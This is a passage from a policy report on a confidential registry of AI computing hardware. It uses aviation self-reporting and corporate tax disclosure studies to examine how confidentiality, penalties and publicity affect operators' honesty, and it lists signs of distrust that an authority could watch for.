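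*Corporate Tax Disclosure* (Hoopes, Robinson and Slemrod, 2023) describes an American programme in which companies disclose more to the tax agency and accept audits in real time. In return, the agency settles their tax questions early. Many companies have volunteered, which suggests that a prompt and definite answer can matter as much to them as secrecy. A registry could tell an operator within weeks whether it accepts its reported chip count, to avoid a dispute years later.

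### Pilots who report their own mistakes

The Aviation Safety Reporting System collects reports from American pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew about incidents that endangered safety. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, pays for the system, but the space agency NASA runs it. NASA removes information that identifies people before others can use the reports. According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, this arrangement separates people who report safety problems from those who enforce the rules. Before the system existed, United Airlines reported an incident that foreshadowed a fatal 1974 TWA crash, and the FAA said it did not know what to do with the information.

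Pilots who file reports get some protection from penalties as well as confidentiality. A federal regulation quoted by NASA (2016) forbids the FAA from using the reports, or information derived from them, in enforcement, except in cases of accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can waive the penalty for a pilot who filed a report. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* explains that the FAA treats filing as a sign of a constructive attitude.

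The system received its millionth report in 2012. Its director, Linda Connell, told NBAA (2012), the business aviation association, that in 36 years it had never violated the confidentiality of anyone who reported. It received about 60,000 reports a year in 2012 and 94,302 in 2017. The reports led to the "sterile cockpit" rule, which restricts pilots to essential tasks during critical phases of flight.

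These numbers show that people will report their own mistakes on a large scale, but not that confidentiality is the reason. Every reporter gets both confidentiality and a chance of avoiding punishment, so nobody can separate their effects. Growth in air traffic and awareness of the system may also have raised the numbers. The number of reports does not show how accurate they are, although pilots have little reason to distort the truth if it is unlikely to harm them.

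A compute registry could not offer operators the same terms as the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA (2017) stresses is for learning, not for enforcement or accountability. A registry has to support enforcement. If operators could escape punishment by reporting their own violations, one might carry out a forbidden training run and report it afterwards. The aviation rules exclude crimes from protection for much the same reason.

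The system's treatment of honest mistakes is the part worth copying. An operator that discovers it left 800 chips out of its last report may keep quiet if correcting the figure triggers a fine. The law could waive the fine for an operator that corrects an accidental error promptly and before inspectors have chosen its site. The waiver should not cover chips used in a forbidden run. An office separate from the enforcement staff could receive the corrections, but it would have to pass on the new figures, because the treaty body needs them.

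NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* describes programmes run by individual airlines, in which pilots report problems to their employer and the FAA provides limited immunity. Data centre companies could set up similar channels so that a technician could report a miscount without endangering a colleague's job. But because there are only a few large operators, it would be hard to keep anyone anonymous.

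### How secrecy can protect a false report

Secrecy also makes some lies safer for firms, because residents, suppliers and researchers cannot check a confidential file, and only the officials who read it can catch a false figure.

In the model, secrecy could cancel out the benefit of confidentiality by making lies harder to detect. Suppose better security cuts the risk of a leak from 4% to 2%. With a 30% chance of detection, the operator tells the truth if the leak risk is below 3%, so the better security makes it switch from lying to telling the truth. But if the same secrecy shuts out outside observers and detection falls to 15%, the limit drops to 1.5% and the operator keeps lying.

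Several studies have found that publicity changes how companies behave. Soffe and Incerti (2026), in *Anticipatory Effects of Corporate Tax Shaming*, studied European companies after the EU announced that large multinationals would have to publish tax data by country. Companies under heavier media scrutiny and with published ratings of their environmental and social conduct raised their effective tax rates by 5 to 8 percentage points before the data came out. AI companies attract at least as much attention, so publicity might influence them too.

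An earlier rule applied to banks but not to insurers. *Banks' tax disclosure, financial secrecy, and tax haven heterogeneity* found that European banks cut their number of tax-haven subsidiaries by about a third compared with insurers. Much of the decline came from havens with little economic importance, so the banks may have given up the subsidiaries that looked worst and were least useful to them.

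Other research offers less support for publicity. In their 2023 review, Hoopes and colleagues found little evidence that disclosure rules meant to raise tax revenue had done so. Their Australian study cites research on companies that left significant tax-haven subsidiaries out of public filings, although the law required companies to list them. Publication exposes an omission only if somebody has the information and the motive to look for it.

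All these studies measure taxes paid or subsidiaries held, and a company can pay more tax without its reports becoming more accurate. They are stronger evidence that outsiders pressure companies than that outsiders find errors.

Outsiders could challenge a false power figure for a very large site, but they can check almost nothing at a site with a few hundred chips. Keeping registry data secret therefore prevents the most outside checking at large sites, where secrecy also protects the least. This is another reason to publish the location and power of large sites and rely on inspectors for small ones.

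Chip counts, tenants and training runs would stay secret at sites of every size, so the authority would have to make up for the missing outside checks. It could compare declarations with electricity bills and chip sellers' records. In the first example, these checks would have to keep the detection rate at 30% or more for the 3% limit to hold. The authority could measure this rate by having a separate team plant known errors in test files and counting how many the staff find.

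### Signs of distrust

An authority can look for signs of distrust in how operators' reporting changes, though it cannot observe trust directly. Each of the signs below also has an innocent explanation.

| Sign | What operators may be doing | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| More sites or subsidiaries just below the reporting threshold | Splitting their holdings to avoid reporting | Smaller sites are easier to connect to the grid |
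| Blank fields mostly under tenants and training runs | Withholding what would hurt most in a leak | Contracts keep the operator from knowing what its tenants do |
| Training reports that arrive long after power figures | Waiting until the information has lost its value | Training figures take longer to compile |
| Chip counts repeatedly below what sellers' records suggest | Hiding chips | Some chips are in storage or under repair |
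| A sudden drop in voluntary corrections | Concealing mistakes for fear of punishment | Record-keeping has improved |
| Requests for the highest classification level on routine entries | Preparing for a leak they expect | A new lawyer is being cautious |

The direction of errors is especially useful for distinguishing honest mistakes from concealment. Honest mistakes should make some counts too high and others too low, whereas a company hiding chips will report too few. If most discrepancies across the registry are undercounts, carelessness is a poor explanation.

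The authority should also record the reasons operators give for leaving fields blank. Aliprandi, Cretu and Valuta did this in *Comply, Refuse, or Defer* (2026) for the first reports under the EU's public tax disclosure rules. They read 164 reports from 144 multinationals in full and classified each by how complete it was and how the company explained any gaps. The authority could do the same every year to see whether more operators cite fear of disclosure.

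Statistical tests work best with many reports. The EU database covers enough sites to reveal a cluster of sites just below a threshold. A country with five large operators would have to examine each one separately, and one company's change of accounting system could look like a trend. Officials could also have an outside researcher ask the employees who prepare the reports what worries them, without telling the authority which company said what.

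A leak would give the authority its best chance to measure how trust in confidentiality affects reporting. It could compare the next reports from operators whose data leaked with those from other operators, and check both sets against electricity use and sellers' records. If only the first group began to file late or declare fewer chips than the records implied, the leak would be the likely cause. The comparison requires several quarters of reports from before the leak, so the authority should record filing dates, blank fields and discrepancies from the time the registry opens.
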